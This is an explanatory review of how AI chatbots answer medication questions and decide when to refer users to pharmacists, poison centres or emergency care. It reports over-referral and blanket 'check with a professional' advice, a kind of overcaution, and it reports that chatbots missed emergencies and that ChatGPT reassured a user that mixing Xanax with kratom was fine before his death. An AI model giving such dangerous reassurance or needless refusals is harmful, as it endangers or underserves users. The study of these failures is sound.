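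Someone with a troublesome side effect from an antidepressant usually needs advice to keep taking it until they speak to the prescriber, which they should do soon. They also need safety-net advice, because some symptoms can't wait for that call. New suicidal thoughts need urgent help, as does a high fever with stiff muscles in someone taking an antipsychotic.

### What the raters did not score

None of these studies gave a separate score for advising someone to see a professional. Such advice could affect the results only indirectly:

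| Study | What the team scored | How a hand-off could count |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Directness, accuracy, completeness, relevance | Might lose marks as an indirect answer |
| Andrikyan and colleagues | Completeness, accuracy, readability; harm for 20 answers | As one statement among many, if drugs.com had it too |
| *Comparative Analysis* | Accuracy, rigour, applicability, logic, brevity, plain language | As part of a complete or individual answer |
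| Pornwattanakavee and Leelakanok | Correctness, completeness, risk | A missing one could be "high risk" if it delayed treatment |
| Yorkston and colleagues | Content, usefulness for managing the patient, harm | As part of managing the patient |
| Chandra and colleagues | Tone, readability, agreement with a doctor, practicality | As a suggestion, if the doctor had made it too |
| Sabel and colleagues | No formal evaluation | Not scored |

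The gap goes beyond these seven. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, by Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal, reviews 14 studies published up to January 2025 and lists the outcomes each one reported. Accuracy, completeness and safety come up repeatedly, but referral isn't on the list.

Under Grossman and colleagues' criteria, a model that rightly sent someone to a pharmacist could have failed for not answering. Yorkston and colleagues began every question with "I'm a pharmacist", which gave the chatbot little reason to recommend one. So the scores in these studies don't show how well a model hands off.

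### Where a true answer isn't enough

Models can safely answer questions that have the same answer for nearly everyone, such as what a medicine is for, how it works, how to store it, or what a word on the label means. The Thai results support this for general product information. Sending someone to a pharmacist to ask what "take with food" means would be over-referral. Models are also fairly good at putting a prescriber's decision into plain words. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, health professionals gave ChatGPT-4.0's instructions a median score of 88.4, compared with 66.5 for a small Llama model.

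Omission is the main risk when an answer is safe only under certain conditions. "Yes, isotretinoin works well for acne" is true, but someone who could become pregnant also needs to know about contraception. Similar omissions include leaving out "weekly" in an answer about methotrexate, giving inhaler instructions without specifying the device, and listing antidepressant side effects without the danger of stopping suddenly. A developer could keep a short list of essential points for each medicine, similar to the Finnish specification, and have software check each reply against it. If a point depends on the user's circumstances, the model should ask about them and hand off if the user's answer reveals a problem.

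The list of warnings has to stay short. Including every known warning would raise a model's completeness score, but a simvastatin user who has just started clarithromycin could easily miss the line about their antibiotic among 295 interactions.

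## How models choose the level of care

A model can correctly decide that a user needs a human and still refer them to a service that can't help, or tell them to make contact within two days when they need help tonight. Most tests of how models choose the level of care use symptoms, such as wheezing or a headache, and few of the cases involve medicines. The possible answers usually range from staying at home to going to an emergency department, with no option for a pharmacist or a poison centre. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models judge urgency than of how well they choose a service.

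### Sixty cases and four letters

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, starting two days after its launch on 7 January 2026. The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether something made care hard to reach.

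Each response had to include one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors set the right answers. Half the cases had one right letter, and the other half had two neighbouring letters that were both acceptable. For the cases with one right letter, the results were:

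| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Over-referral of the home cases was much more common without test results (95.3%) than with them (34.4%), and most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no test results. Some of these errors are mild. ChatGPT Health sent a young adult with bleeding haemorrhoids to a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, but many doctors would also want to see that patient.

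The 51.6% error rate comes from 64 responses about two illnesses, though the Digital Health News headline *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* makes it sound like a rate for emergencies in general. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma attacks and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood.

After a referee questioned the small sample, the team tested four more emergencies, all textbook cases: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across these four and the two emergencies tested earlier, it recommended care that was too slow in 33 of 192 responses, or about one in six. That figure depends on which emergencies the team picked, so it isn't a general rate.

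### Describing the danger, then advising a wait

One asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. A blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. Someone breathing fast should have a low level, so a raised one suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health called the result "an early sign you're not ventilating as well" but still chose C, because the patient could speak in full sentences.

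In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but described it as early or mild and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency because it can get worse within hours. All five errors occurred when the case included test results. ChatGPT Health was right all 16 times when the results were left out, so the normal readings among them may have led it to underestimate the urgency.

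Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. The chatbots often recognized in their explanations that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified a slower response by pointing out that the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. In these cases and the asthma case, the chatbots seem to have treated a missing textbook sign as a reason to wait. That would be dangerous with a paracetamol overdose, which may produce no signs on the first day.

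These errors could not have been identified from the models' stated confidence. The psychiatric chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict whether it was right on a given case.

### When the family thinks it's nothing

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its advice when friends or family played the symptoms down (odds ratio 11.7). This result applies only to cases with two acceptable answers, where the share of responses that differed from the baseline rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The raw odds increased by a factor of about 4.5, and the published ratio is higher because it compares responses within the same case.

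The effect is real but less alarming than it looks from the number alone. Of the 40 responses that shifted, with or without a reassuring relative, 21 moved towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these cases fell below the lowest acceptable level. A reassuring relative made no significant difference in the cases that had one correct answer and needed a doctor within two days.

Users asking about medicines may well add this kind of reassurance themselves. A remark like "My husband says two extra won't hurt" is not evidence that the dose is safe, and it shouldn't change the model's answer.

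### What the answer format changed

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the test because real conversations often include follow-up questions that can change the assessment of risk, Gizmodo reported. A referee had already argued that real patients don't write prompts like those in the test, and that a chatbot might hedge more if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their cases were complete and clearly written, so real users would probably get worse advice.

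Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested these arguments on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original 60 cases without the variations in race, relatives and so on. On the four emergency cases behind the 51.6%, the share of answers scored as too slow depended heavily on the format:

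| Format | Scored as too slow |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, one letter only | 20.8% |

Free answers did worse, the opposite of what the objection implies. But every free answer scored as too slow had received a C, the letter for two days, and the ones the team describes told the patient to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to choose between two days and immediately.

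Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. This is close to good safety-net advice, but a one-message test can't show whether the patient would follow it. Requiring a letter can also lead a model to choose less urgent care. On an asthma case the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose D in 25 tries when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers.

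Format does not explain all of the failures. All six newer models chose D every time they were given the original prompt for the asthma case with test results. ChatGPT Health had answered C to the same prompt and to 13 of the 16 variations. The right answer to the asthma case without test results is more debatable, because the doctor who audited the replication did not agree that the patient needed an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since narrowed that claim, and the results support the narrower one.

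### Fewer missed emergencies, many needless visits

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the full set of 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 12.5% of the emergency responses, all in cases without test results. A relative's reassurance had no measurable effect. But OpenEvidence over-referred 68.0% of the cases suited to care at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

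It also declined to choose a level of care in 65 responses, all for milder cases described by symptoms alone. Declining might be sensible if it leads to a follow-up question, but someone with a minor symptom who gets no answer may go to a doctor to be safe.

The psychiatric chatbots also tended to recommend care that was too urgent, which accounted for 97.1% of their errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, found that newer models' errors were more evenly split. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses and too urgent in 5.3%. In high-risk cases, however, its recommendations were not urgent enough 8% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

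A model can also refer too early, before it has the facts to choose a service. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models the patient's information in stages and scored what they told the patient to do at each one. When the right move was to ask for more information, the models did so 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away.

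The same instruction lowered the models' accuracy on self-care cases from 54.7% to 45.3%. The dosing checklist in DoseBench similarly made models too cautious to be useful. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that needed self-care or a question. Gemini Pro did so in 14.6% of them, but it failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it. The team capped the length of replies, which may have cut off some advice.

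A reply can contain the right action but put it where the reader may miss it. Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It advised lying down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through possible causes including medicines, and put its questions last. A dizzy person might not read that far. The chatbot also didn't ask about new medicines, which was the most important question for someone who had started a blood pressure tablet that week.

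Asking follow-up questions helps only if the model uses the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence (2026)* tested models at five points in conversations between emergency nurses and patients, and found that information given after the patient's main complaint did not improve the models' choices. In *CARE-Bench*, by contrast, models were more accurate once they had all the patient's information. The difference may come from the models or the cases, but developers shouldn't assume that a chatbot that asks good questions also uses the answers.

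*ALLMTS (2026)* describes a system in which a language model reads the patient's message and answers the questions in a nurse line's guidelines. Ordinary code then assigns the level of care that goes with the first "yes", as a nurse would. The system chose the right level 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the language model alone, and over-referral fell from 44% to 2%.

### What gets lost between a person and a model

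All these tests give the model a message that somebody else wrote. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) instead studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), writing their own messages. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

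When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

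The transcripts show that information was lost at two points, the first between the person and the model. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, much less often than when they worked alone. Of the 30 conversations the team read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. One user with gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

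The second loss is larger and happens when information passes from the model back to the person. The models often mentioned the right condition, but people left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

In the most worrying example, two people with the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in their scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The sudden start is an important clue that GPT-4o could have asked about, though Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency. Another conversation included part of an American phone number and the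 Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

The team collected these conversations in late 2024, and all three models are now old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing urgent cases and asking for context, and that doctors found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in its replies than in replies written by other doctors. These results concern the first loss, but they do not show whether users pick out the right instruction and follow it.

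A model answering a medication question reduces the first loss by asking about other products and earlier doses. It can reduce the second by ending with one instruction that is hard to misread, such as "Call the poison centre now, before you take anything else," instead of a list of options.

### When a pharmacist is the wrong place

Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a hand-off that worked. The woman had taken her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. It told her to call the American poison line and gave her the number. Within minutes, a specialist was assessing the medicine and her stage of pregnancy.

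Drummond reports in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* that ChatGPT assured a 19-year-old in California that taking the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, would smooth out his high. The combination slowed his breathing and he died.

The triage tests barely cover such cases. None of the scenarios used by Ramaswamy and colleagues involves somebody who has taken too much of a medicine or who is bleeding while on a blood thinner. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists medication safety among the team's plans. In the closest existing scenario, a person who regularly takes anti-inflammatory painkillers has black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The doctors accepted either C or D, so a chatbot could advise waiting up to two days and still be scored as correct. That wait would be too long for someone who also takes a blood thinner.

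The available evidence suggests that models handle obvious emergencies well, though the two studies cited here are small. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet full marks for triage on five first-aid cases, including an opioid overdose. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, which covers patients on cancer drugs, three tools recognized every case in the most urgent category and made their mistakes on the milder ones.

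Medication questions are harder when the emergency isn't obvious from the wording. These events need something faster than a pharmacist:

| What has happened | Where to send the person |
|---|---|
| They accidentally took too much, or someone else's medicine, and feel well | Poison centre, or the national equivalent, immediately |
| They took an overdose on purpose, whatever the amount | Emergency department immediately |
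| After an overdose, they have trouble breathing, have a seizure or are hard to wake | Ambulance |
| After a dose, their face or throat swells or they struggle to breathe | Ambulance, using an adrenaline pen first if they have one |
| They take a blood thinner and have heavy bleeding, black stools or vomit with blood in it | Ambulance or emergency department |
| They take a blood thinner and have hit their head | Emergency department, even if they feel well |

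Telling a user to ask their pharmacist is under-referral when they need more urgent care. The mistake is easy to overlook because the advice sounds cautious and the question is often one a pharmacist would normally answer. Suppose someone on apixaban asks which painkiller they can take for a headache and mentions that they slipped on the stairs this morning. A chatbot that treats this as a drug interaction question might correctly rule out ibuprofen and suggest calling the pharmacy about the rest. But the headache could come from bleeding inside the skull, so this person needs to go to a hospital.

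If a model refers someone to a pharmacist when they need emergency care, a pharmacist who heard the whole story would send them to the emergency department, so the mistake might delay treatment by only an hour. The delay could be much longer on a Saturday night, when the pharmacy is shut until Monday. By then, the antidote for a paracetamol overdose might no longer work well. Any hand-off to a pharmacist should therefore include a time limit and a second place to call if the pharmacy is closed.

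Sending everyone to an emergency department would avoid these delays but add to the over-referral that most of the triage tests already show. When the person feels well, a poison centre is often the better choice. For Americans who would rather not phone, America's Poison Centers' *AI Medical Diagnosis* points to a 24-hour online tool that uses an algorithm written by experts.

Intentional overdoses need a different response, and ChatGPT Health's safeguard for them was unreliable. It is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in only four. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had not thought of a method, but never for some patients who had thought about taking an overdose. Someone considering an overdose may ask a chatbot only how many tablets are dangerous.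 Giving the maximum dose and suggesting a pharmacist would not address the reason for the question, so the chatbot should ask whether they are thinking of harming themselves.

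## Setting the threshold for a hand-off

A model that hands off more questions will miss fewer people who need a pharmacist, but it will also send more people to one unnecessarily. The developer has to decide how many unnecessary referrals to accept to prevent one miss. A developer who has the model tell everyone to check with a professional is also making this decision. Broadly, the alternatives are to hand off whenever a question matches a list of dangers, or to estimate each user's risk and hand off when it is high enough.

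### Telling everyone to check

Medicines regulators mostly favour telling everyone to check with a professional. In Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025), Ed Middleton of Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, accepts that chatbots can help with general information but says they should not replace a professional's advice. Malaysia's Health Ministry gives similar advice in The Star's *Consult your doctor, not AI chatbots* (2026), telling people not to rely solely on AI to decide whether they need treatment or to buy medicines.

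This policy works even if the model can't tell when it is wrong. The chatbots that left out a warning about contraception gave no sign of the omission, and a pharmacist might have noticed it. A regulator also has to advise the users of every chatbot, good or bad, and "check with a professional" is about the only advice that suits them all.

But people often turn to a chatbot because a professional is hard to reach. Middleton was responding to a survey of 2,000 UK patients by Semble, a healthcare software company, in which 30% were willing to consult AI or social media rather than wait for a clinician. Telling these people to see a clinician puts them back in the queue. In addition, 38% felt uncomfortable mentioning online information to their healthcare provider, so some who do go may not mention the answer they were supposed to check. Joseph Alderman, who leads work on a public safety guide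 described in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *World first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*, argues for helping people use these tools safely because they already use them.

The regulators' wording also does not require a check every time. Middleton exempts general information, and the Malaysian ministry objects to relying "solely" on AI. A developer who follows their guidance still has to decide which questions are general.

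### Keeping a list of dangers

A developer can instead list the medicines, groups of people and events that call for a human, and have software hand off whenever one comes up. Poison centres follow this kind of rule when they send every intentional overdose to hospital. Interaction databases also supply ready-made categories, such as the "Major" grade that DDInter's *Interaction between Ibuprofen and Lithium carbonate* gives that pair.

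Pharmacists can read and debate a list of hand-off triggers, and a tester can check every entry. The same facts also lead to the same decision every time, regardless of the model's confidence. The model only has to recognize the trigger, for example by matching a brand name to lithium.

A list of hand-off triggers treats everyone in a category alike. If pregnancy is on it, even a question about paracetamol for a headache goes to a pharmacist. A new drug will pass as safe until someone adds it. Lists also tend to grow, because a developer is more likely to get blamed for leaving out a danger than for adding an unnecessary one, and a long enough list sends nearly everyone to a pharmacist.

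### Weighing the two mistakes

The third option is to estimate the risk for each user and compare it with a hand-off threshold. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that this user needs a human.
- *U* is the cost of missing that need (under-referral).
- *O* is the cost of an unneeded hand-off (over-referral).
- *f* is the follow-through, the share of users told to consult a human who do so in time.

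If the model answers, the expected cost is *pU*. If it hands off, the user may not have needed it, which adds (1 − *p*)*O*. Or the user may have needed it but not gone, which adds *p*(1 − *f*)*U*. Handing off is better when

(1 − *p*)*O* + *p*(1 − *f*)*U* < *pU*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *f*)*U* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*O* < *pfU*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *fU*)

Suppose missing a needed hand-off is 49 times as bad as making an unneeded one. If every user who is handed off contacts the pharmacist, the threshold is a 1/50, or 2%, probability that the hand-off is needed. If half do, the threshold is 1/25.5, or about 3.9%.

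The 49 is a value judgement, and people may reasonably disagree with it. It means accepting up to 49 needless hand-offs to prevent one miss. In the wisdom-tooth study, this number affects which model does best. GPT-5 raised 195 false alarms and missed one patient. If each miss counts as 49 false alarms, its total is 195 + 49 = 244. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 261 false alarms and missed no patients, for a total of 261. DeepSeek-Chat raised no false alarms but missed 41 patients, for a total of 2,009. DeepSeek-Chat would beat GPT-5 only if a miss were less than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemini would beat GPT-5 only if a miss were more than 66 times as bad.

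The costs also differ between questions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining to answer vary from case to case. If the worst likely outcome is a drowsy afternoon after a hay fever tablet, *U* might be only 4, and the threshold would rise to 20%. An unneeded night in an emergency department is far worse than an unneeded call to a pharmacy. If it is ten times as bad and *U* stays at 49, the threshold for sending someone there instead of answering is about 17%. In a real emergency, *U* is also much larger, which brings the threshold back down.

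### When people don't go

When fewer people follow through, the threshold rises and the model hands off less, because each hand-off prevents less harm while the formula counts the same burden for an unneeded one. This assumes that an unneeded hand-off still burdens people who ignore it, because they leave without an answer. If it burdened only the people who went to the pharmacist, *f* would cancel out and the threshold would stay at 2%. The truth is probably between these two assumptions.

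Either way, changing the threshold does nothing for the people who need help and don't go. Safe interim advice in the same reply can. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 50 need a human, so that *p* is 5%:

| What the model does | Unneeded hand-offs | People left unprotected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone | 0 | 50 | 2,450 |
| Hands off everyone, and all go | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Hands off everyone, and half go | 950 | 25 | 2,175 |
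| The same, with interim advice that protects 20 of the 25 | 950 | 5 | 1,195 |

If half the users stay at home, the hand-off alone is only slightly better than answering everyone. Adding a line such as "don't take any ibuprofen until you've spoken to the pharmacist" recovers most of the lost benefit. The figure of 20 is invented, and some interim advice will protect far fewer people.

The advice has to be safe even if the user never calls the pharmacist. Going without ibuprofen for a few days means some pain or a different painkiller, but going without lithium, which many people take to prevent episodes of bipolar disorder, could bring the illness back.

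### Chow's rule

Letting a machine decline to decide is a much older idea than chatbots. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of which were too worn or smudged to identify. Chow assigned a penalty to each possible outcome in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the machine declines to identify more characters.

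Chow's rule usually sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at *c*. The machine rejects a character when the chance that its best guess is wrong is above *c*. With the values used above, *c* is 1/49, or 2.04%. This is slightly higher than 2% because Chow's rule penalizes every rejection, while the hand-off formula penalizes only unneeded hand-offs.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, a machine choosing between two labels can pick one if its probability is above 80%, whether that probability is 88% or 96%. Similarly, a chatbot with a 2% threshold can hand off without determining whether a user's risk is 10% or 40%. But it does need to distinguish 1% from 3%, which is much harder.

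Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A chatbot could similarly use a very low threshold for lithium and a higher one for hay fever tablets, which would bring back part of the list.

### Where the probability could come from

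The simplest way to get a probability that an answer is correct is to ask the model for one. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine models in May and June 2024. They used 2,522 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The scores were typically above 80, whether or not the answers were right.

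The team compared this with token probability, the probability a language model gives to each possible next token, or small piece of text. In a multiple-choice exam, the probability of the letter the model chooses measures how strongly it favors that answer.

Token probability was much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 70% of the time and the higher token probability 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, stated confidence was no better than guessing, while token probability reached 71%.

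GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Based on the published rates, a chatbot that answered only above the team's cut-off would answer about 717 of every 1,000 questions and get 14 of those wrong. It would hold back the other 283, including 187 that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The cut-off gives equal weight to the share of wrong answers that get through and the share of right answers held back. A developer who thinks letting a wrong answer through is 49 times as bad as holding back a right one would set a different cut-off.

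These results may not carry over to a chat. A written reply has hundreds of tokens, and many of their probabilities reflect the choice of words more than the medical content. Developers also can't always see the probabilities, because OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models. DoseBench found token probabilities less well calibrated than stated confidence. This is consistent with Bentegeac and colleagues' main result, because a score can rank answers well even if it is too high throughout.

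Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Bentegeac and colleagues consider dozens of repeats too slow and expensive for a clinic. A few repeats are practical, but they miss errors the model makes every time, and such errors were common in DoseBench.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 2,000 medical exam questions, using versions with an added option to abstain, with a key fact removed, or with both. Adding the option raised the models' measured uncertainty more than removing the fact did. Part of that may be due to the measure, which counted the options a model still considered plausible, because the abstain option added one more to count. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, which are now old.

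The team then had people review Qwen models' answers to 49 of the questions with a fact removed. The reviewers thought abstaining was right in 38 cases, and the models abstained in 5 of those (13%) and in 2 of the other 11 (18%). On these small numbers, the models were no more likely to abstain when they should have than when they shouldn't have, although the paper describes them as rarely abstaining unnecessarily. They may have missed so many cases partly because they were told in the prompt that one option was correct and were asked for their best effort. A chatbot's instructions should present handing off as a proper response and specify when to use it.

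The last option is to use explicit risk features instead of the model's self-assessment. The model would read the conversation for facts such as pregnancy, kidney disease, an unknown dose or a drug with a narrow safety margin. Software would then look up how often pharmacists reviewing similar chats had decided that the person needed a human. This requires many reviews, because even if pharmacists read 150 chats of one kind and find none that needed a human, the true rate could still be about 2%, which is the threshold. For rare combinations of features there will never be enough chats, so a fixed rule written by experts is the better choice.

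### Sure of the answer, but not safe to leave

Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers all measure how unsure the model is of its answer. That was enough for Chow's machine, because its only possible error was misreading a character. But the *p* in the hand-off formula is the probability that the person asking needs a human's help, and they may need it even when the model is certain and correct.

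For example, a model can be certain, and correct, that 3 g of paracetamol is below the poison centres' threshold for an adult, but someone who took it to harm themselves still needs an emergency department. A model may also be unsure whether a brand of vitamin C comes in a chewable form, but that question doesn't need a pharmacist. The reply can state that uncertainty and suggest checking the box.

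A chatbot therefore needs separate checks for uncertainty and danger. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two suitable designs. A "separated" rejector screens each case before the main model processes it, and a "dependent" rejector checks the main model's output, usually its confidence. For medication questions, a separated rejector could look for overdoses, warning symptoms and high-risk medicines, while a dependent one could look for low-confidence answers. Either could trigger a hand-off on its own.

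Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish two sources of doubt. One is ambiguity, which can arise when the description of the case leaves out a deciding fact. The other is novelty, when a case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about a drug approved last month. Asking the user can often clear up ambiguity, but it won't help much with a new drug.

### Back pain, ibuprofen and lithium

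Suppose someone writes that their back hurts after moving furniture and asks whether they can take ibuprofen. The model has four possible responses.

The model could answer, "Yes, at the dose on the packet." That is right for most adults and would be enough if the chat already showed that this person was healthy and took no other medicines.

The model could answer and add safety-net advice. For example, it could tell someone with back pain to go to an emergency department if they have numbness around the groin or new trouble passing urine, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. The model could also list the medicines that don't mix with ibuprofen, but that gives weaker protection. The NHS's *Taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements* has a long list that includes lithium, but warns that the list is incomplete. Someone whose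 box is labelled Priadel, a British brand of lithium, may not realize that the list applies to them.

The model could ask, "What other medicines do you take, and do you have any kidney, heart or stomach problems?" This is the best response to the first message, because the reply could reverse the advice. The formula also supports asking. When *p* is exactly 2% and everyone follows through, answering and handing off each have an expected loss of 0.98, nearly the full loss from an unneeded hand-off. A question that settled the matter would avoid that loss and take the user a few seconds to answer.

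The person replies that they only take lithium. The model can now be very sure of the facts, and it should hand off at this point. Ibuprofen makes the kidneys clear less lithium. TEWV's *SBARD in Relation to Potentially Dangerous Interaction Between Lithium and Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2012), a safety notice from a mental health trust in northern England, puts the rise in lithium levels at anywhere from 10% to 400%, starting after a few days or as late as several months. Someone with a typical level of 0.8 mmol/l could end up anywhere from 0.88, which is harmless, to 4.0, which could kill them. Nobody can tell from a chat how large the rise will be. Taking ibuprofen only when the pain is bad, as most people with a sore back would, makes the effect less predictable.

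The advice for patients is stricter than the advice for clinicians. YoungMinds, a British mental health charity, tells people on lithium not to take ibuprofen at all, while TEWV allows prescribers to combine the two with extreme caution if essential. Both make sense, because prescribers can order extra blood tests that patients at home can't arrange themselves.

The model should tell this person not to take ibuprofen or similar painkillers such as naproxen, and to keep taking the lithium as prescribed. It should tell them to call their pharmacist today, mention the lithium and ask what they can take for their back. Until then, paracetamol at the packet dose is the usual alternative, if nothing else rules it out. The model should ask whether they have already taken any ibuprofen. If they have been taking it for several days, they should contact the prescriber the same day about a blood test.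 If they are vomiting, shaking badly, unsteady or slurring their words, they should go to an emergency department.

A call to the pharmacist is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of a mistake, so it is justified even for someone who hasn't taken any ibuprofen and whose question is answered by "don't". The trust's notice lists 20 drugs of this type, some of them sold without a prescription, and a person in pain may well try another one. Even hospital staff make mistakes with these drugs. The trust had received three incident reports in six months about inpatients on lithium whose prescribers had added one of them "as required", without extra blood tests.

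A stock referral would also have sent this person to a pharmacist, but without the advice not to take ibuprofen that night. A chatbot that handed off only uncertain cases would not have handed off this one, because the answer was clear. A list of drugs that trigger a hand-off would have caught it if the list included lithium, but only after the model had asked what else the person was taking.

The advice changes if a doctor who knows about the lithium has already prescribed regular ibuprofen. The doctor may have set the lithium dose with the ibuprofen in mind, so stopping the ibuprofen suddenly could make the lithium level fall too low. The trust recommends extra blood tests for four weeks after someone stops one of these painkillers. This person should not change either medicine on a chatbot's advice, and should ask the prescriber that day whether the blood tests are up to date.

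## Measuring hand-offs that are unneeded or missed

Counting missed and unneeded hand-offs requires a reference standard, meaning a decision about which users needed a human. Most studies leave this decision to experts, which is sensible, but experts' judgments about medication questions are inconsistent.

### Ten psychiatrists and 38 questions

*Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (August 2026) asked ten psychiatrists whether patients needed to discuss each of 38 common questions about the antidepressant escitalopram with a doctor. The psychiatrists said yes 84.5% of the time. The questions included how escitalopram works and why people take it, both of which a leaflet can answer.

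The psychiatrists also agreed little with one another. Kendall's W across their ratings was 0.110, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

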